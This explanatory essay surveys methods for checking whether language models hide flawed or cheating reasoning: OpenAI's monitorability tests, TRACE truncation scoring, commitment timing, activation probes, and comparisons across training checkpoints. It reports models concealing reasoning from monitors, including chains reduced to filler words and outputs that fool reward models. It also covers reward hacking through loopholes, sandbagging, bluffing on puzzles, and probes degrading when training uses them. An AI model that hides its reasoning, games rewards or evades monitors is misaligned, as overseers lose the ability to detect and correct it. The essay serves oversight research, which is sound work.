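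Intervention tests need a further adjustment because they can undercount the answers that a hint caused. Suppose a model with no hint picks a certain option 25% of the time by guessing. Given a hint toward that option, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks the option 85% of the time. The hint caused 80 of those 85 percentage points, but researchers see only the two totals and can attribute just the difference, 60 points, to the hint. OpenAI would therefore give a monitor full marks for sensitivity once it flagged 60/85, or 71%, of the answers that match the hint. A monitor that flagged exactly 71%, all correctly, would still miss a quarter of the answers that the hint caused.

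*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that this kind of test leaves out interventions that influence the reasoning without changing the outcome, such as when a model copies a hint to an answer it would have reached anyway. OpenAI recommends open-ended questions on which the model would rarely give the target answer without the intervention, because this gap then nearly disappears.

### What OpenAI's tests found

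OpenAI found that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor, and that monitors given only the chain did much better than those given only the model's actions and final answer. But monitors can still fail when the model needs its chain to reach the answer. Bürger and colleagues found such failures after adapting OpenAI's score to count only those cases.

To study model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied about 100-fold, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same data. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the drawback of choosing the smaller model a "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

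OpenAI tracked monitorability during two large reinforcement learning runs, for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both runs, monitorability rose at first and then stayed roughly level, except for a considerable dip midway through the Codex Max run. These changes mostly followed the length of the chains of thought. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning at that scale didn't materially reduce monitorability, but stressed that it had only two runs.

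That finding doesn't hold for every later model, since OpenAI's standard tests showed a clear decline for GPT-6 Astra. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that the decline came from tests where a model might have a reason to keep its reasoning private, such as tests involving sabotage or health questions. Those tests may also need less written reasoning, so the pattern doesn't establish a motive.

In a small number of cases during OpenAI's training runs, text in the model's final response fooled the monitors. On inspection, this text seemed designed to fool a reward model.

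OpenAI also tested whether its evaluation suite could detect deliberate concealment. It rewarded a model of about o4-mini's size for chains of thought that made its later actions hard to predict. The monitorability score fell sharply, at first because the chains became much shorter. Later, some chains consisted only of filler words such as "Weasel". In a second run, OpenAI penalised chains that mentioned any of three topics, including reward hacking. Only one of the 13 evaluations clearly detected the change, so a developer using only the other twelve could easily have missed it.

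In April 2026, OpenAI released most of the datasets and the scoring code for its monitorability evaluations. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) also corrected a misleading result from the original study. Monitorability had seemed to fall late in training on a sandbagging test, which gives a model a reason to underperform on purpose, because the model had almost stopped underperforming. When the intervention has no effect on a question, chance alone makes it appear to have one about half the time, and the monitor then loses marks for failing to find an influence that doesn't exist.

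The new code uses 60% of the samples for each question to decide whether the intervention had a real effect, and the other 40% to calculate the score. With this change, too few usable questions remained from about step 600 onwards to report a score. The apparent growth in concealment was mostly noise from a behaviour that was disappearing.

Outside researchers have begun to use the tests. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) ran six of them on 12 models to see whether models with more control over their chains were harder to monitor. The relationship varied with the kind of control and the test, so developers can't use a controllability score in place of measuring monitorability. Another weakness of OpenAI's own comparisons is that all the monitors were OpenAI models, which may read the chains of related models more easily than those of other companies' models.

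### When the answer was settled

Other tests measure how early in its chain of thought the model could have given its answer, regardless of the chain's wording. They build on the truncation tests of 2023. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called TRACE, based on the assumption that exploiting a loophole takes less work than solving the problem.

TRACE cuts a chain of thought at several points and forces the model to answer at each one. In mathematics, it samples five answers per cut and records their average reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve that plots this reward against the share of the chain written before the cut. The score is 1 if the forced answers earn the full reward from the start, and 0.5 if they earn nothing until halfway and the full reward afterwards. TRACE flags a response as suspicious if its score is above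 the model's average before reinforcement learning.

The team trained small Qwen and Llama models on tasks with loopholes. In one mathematics task, the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem ID. In one problem, the model had to count the ways to arrange seven books on a shelf under certain conditions. The correct answer was 48. The model reached it through a false step, writing that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48, although the product is 96. Its chain of thought never mentions the ID.

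To find out which responses depended on the loophole, the researchers replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. This let them label responses without reading the chain of thought. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter text monitor. In programming, TRACE scored 0.6, compared with less than 0.1 for a 32-billion-parameter monitor. When only about a quarter of the training problems had the hint, TRACE still scored above 0.8.

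TRACE scores can also help developers find a loophole they don't know about. The team sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model what distinguished them, and the model identified the problem ID. The same procedure failed when the team grouped responses by the text monitor's verdicts instead.

TRACE detects early answers rather than bad reasoning, so it should flag the recalled solution to the equation, but not a lucky solution if the model had to work through the false rule to get the roots. It also can't assess a response without a chain of thought. One small model in the study stopped writing chains altogether, and the team had to leave it out.

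TRACE also needs a reward, so it can't be used where there is no way to check answers. *Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by comparing each forced answer with the model's own final answer. Let c(t) be the share of answers forced after t tokens that match the final one. The main measure is the earliest point in the chain at which c(t) reaches 0.8, or four matches out of five.

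In one experiment, a small Qwen model answered 50 grade-school word problems, once normally and once with the correct answer added as a hint. The median point at which the model committed to an answer was 73% of the way through the chain without the hint and 3% with it. The measure had an AUROC of 0.878, so if we picked one normal and one hinted response at random, the commitment would come later in the normal one about 88% of the time, counting ties as half.

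The difference is clear, but the test was easy because the hint stayed in the prompt, where the model could copy it when giving its forced answers. The experiment shows that a shortcut available in the prompt can be detected from the timing, but not that the method would find one the model had learned during training.

### Innocent reasons for an early answer

A model may settle on its answer early because the problem is easy. On a multiple-choice question, it may also guess correctly before working anything out. Wang, Joshi and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice questions relied less on their chains of thought, which makes the point at which they settle on an answer less informative.

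Padding has a similar effect. Suppose a model always finds the answer after 600 tokens, but training lengthens its reasoning from 800 tokens to 2,000. The model now finds the answer 30% of the way through instead of 75%, although it does the same work to find it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring this effect on questions without loopholes and adjusting the threshold.

A model may be able to give an answer early in its reasoning without having settled on it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a stricter test on arithmetic problems, which counted an early correct answer only if no wrong answer followed it. Models could often answer correctly from the prompt alone, but they usually reached a stable answer only near the end of the chain of thought. A test that stopped at the first correct answer would have made them appear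 to settle much earlier than they did.

Some of the text a model writes after settling on an answer may be useful checking. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that models often considered other answers before settling on one, and that later steps seemed to have no influence on the result. But a check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged, so it would look useless in this kind of test even if it would have caught an error had there been one.

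Early commitment can also reveal bad reasoning that isn't concealed. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a model settled on answers suggested by surface features of the question, with no hint in the prompt. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned the fact that should have changed its answer, but the answer stayed the same. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) notes that models can commit early to wrong answers as well as right ones.

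For these reasons, Shen and colleagues treat early commitment as grounds for suspicion rather than proof. It is most useful for comparing the same problem with and without a shortcut, or for choosing which responses people should examine.

### Reading the activations

Probes look for evidence in the activations instead of the text. A linear probe computes

score = w · z + b

where z is the list of activations at some point in the network. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to examples with known labels, such as honest and cheating responses.

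*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested linear probes on open models that had learned to hide cheating from a text monitor. The models had been rewarded both for the task and for satisfying the monitor. Probes on the activations from their reasoning still had a high true positive rate, which suggests that a model can remove evidence of cheating from its text while keeping it in its activations. The probes' usefulness in practice also depends on how often they raise false alarms, as the base-rate example shows.

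Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied logic puzzles that a program could solve exactly. Each puzzle gave some facts and rules and asked whether a certain conclusion followed. The reward paid an amount b for claiming without proof that it did, and an amount r for showing correctly that it didn't. If a model's attempts to show this succeed a share p of the time, honesty should pay better on puzzles where the conclusion doesn't follow when

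p × r > b

One model started with p = 0.77, so at b = 1, honesty would earn more reward than bluffing if r were above about 1.3. In runs of at least 100 updates, no model above this threshold ended up bluffing nearly all the time. Most models below it did, but a few just below it improved quickly enough to stay honest. On the simpler puzzles, a probe fitted before training could still read the true answer after the model had learned to bluff.

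Other probes have failed badly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study in which deception probes had an average AUROC of 0.376 on unfamiliar material after RLVR, below the 0.5 expected from chance, even though the training had never used the probes. The choice of examples used to fit the probes may explain some of these failures. If the model always tells the truth in those examples, a probe can't learn to distinguish the true answer from the answer the model is about to give. When the model lies, the probe may then identify the lie as the true answer. In the paper's own experiments, probes fitted only to honest examples scored near zero in some tests, while probes fitted to a mix of honest and deceptive examples scored 1.

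### What happens when training uses the probe

If probes can detect hidden cheating, developers may want to penalise whatever a probe flags. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, show why the details of such a penalty matter. If the penalty equals the probe's score, its gradient has two parts:

∇penalty = average of [score × ∇log P_θ(o | q) + ∇score]

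The first part is the ordinary policy gradient, which makes outputs with high scores less likely. The second part changes the activations that a given text produces, so the score can fall even if the text stays the same. Developers can remove the second part by treating the score as a fixed number.

In the team's experiments on reward hacking, training with both parts reduced the hacking but made the original probe much less reliable. A new linear probe fitted to the trained model could detect the hacking again. When training used only the first part, the original probe stayed largely reliable. This is encouraging, but the activations still change during training, and the model may learn to write outputs that the probe misses.

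Fel and colleagues describe three ways a probe can stop working. The information may move to a different direction in the activations, where a new linear probe can find it. It may take a more complex form that only a nonlinear probe can detect. Or it may disappear from that layer, so no probe there can find it.

Activations can drift even when training never uses the probe. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a public Olmo model through reinforcement learning on code. Their probe did not detect cheating; it identified which task the prompt had assigned to a given name. The original probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, but a refitted probe reached 0.792, so about half of the apparent loss came from using an old probe on a changed model.

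Refitting requires labelled examples from the new model. To label hidden cheating, researchers again need a test that detects it without relying on the chain of thought.

### Comparing a model before and after training

A developer could find out what outcome training did to a model's reasoning by applying several of these methods to copies of the model saved before, during and after the run. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of image models, used a test set that was built before reinforcement learning began, contained the same examples at every checkpoint and was never used in the reward. Those rules would be sensible here too.

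Human graders would first mark wrong steps in solutions with right answers, without knowing which checkpoint wrote each solution. The main comparison should use problems that both checkpoints solve, so that a change in the mix of problems doesn't distort it. This takes a lot of grading. If the share of flawed solutions fell from 10% to 8%, about 1,600 solutions from each checkpoint would be barely enough to distinguish the fall from chance, assuming independent samples.

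Altering steps in the chain of thought would show whether they still matter to the answer. Adding a hint to the prompt would show whether the chain leaves out something that influenced the answer. These tests are most informative on problems the model can't solve without a chain of thought.

Pairs of similar problems can reveal hidden flaws without relying on the text of the written solution, as a test for such flaws must. The false rule from the lucky solution gives the right roots for (x + 3)(2 − x) = 4, but the wrong ones, 3 and −4, for (x + 3)(2 − x) = 6. A model that solves the first equation and answers 3 and −4 to the second has probably used the rule on both, however tidy its solutions look, because a careless slip would rarely produce exactly those two numbers.

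Suppose a developer tests 1,000 such pairs. Before training, 200 pairs show this pattern, and graders can see the rule in 180 of the solutions to the first equation. After training, 150 pairs show the pattern, but graders can see the rule in only 30 of those solutions. Visible errors have fallen by 83% while use of the rule has fallen by 25%, so most of the apparent improvement comes from concealment.

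Together, the tests can separate outcomes that look alike in the text:

| Answers typical of the false rule | Rule visible in the solution | Effect of changing a step | Most likely result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Less often | Still large | Sounder reasoning |
| As many | As often | Still large | Flaws tolerated |
| As many | Less often | Any | Flaws hidden |
| Few throughout | Rarely | Much smaller | Steps no longer needed for the answer |

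Detectors can extend the comparison to tasks without such pairs, provided the developer remeasures their error rates at each checkpoint. In the base-rate example, the detector with both rates at 0.9 flagged 1,160 responses. If training changed only the model's style and the false alarm rate rose from 10% to 12%, the detector would flag 1,356. A developer using the old error rates would then estimate that 4.5% of responses hid a flaw, although the true share was still 2%. For probes, the developer should report results from both the original probe and a refitted one, to distinguish a change in how the model represents information from a loss of that information.

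The reward should not depend on these detectors. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores would teach a model to cheat in ways that need the full chain of thought, though they didn't test this. Using a detector to choose between training runs also favours models that the detector fails to flag, even if the reward doesn't depend on it. A developer should therefore use at least one detector only for the final comparison.

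A before-and-after comparison can't show that the outcome reward caused a change, because other parts of the training could have caused it. The developer also needs a control, such as copies of the model trained on the same problems but rewarded for sound reasoning steps, and several runs of each kind to measure random variation.

A model could still behave differently on the tests if it recognises them. Pairs of ordinary algebra problems have an advantage because they look less like a test of honesty than a message about unauthorised access does.
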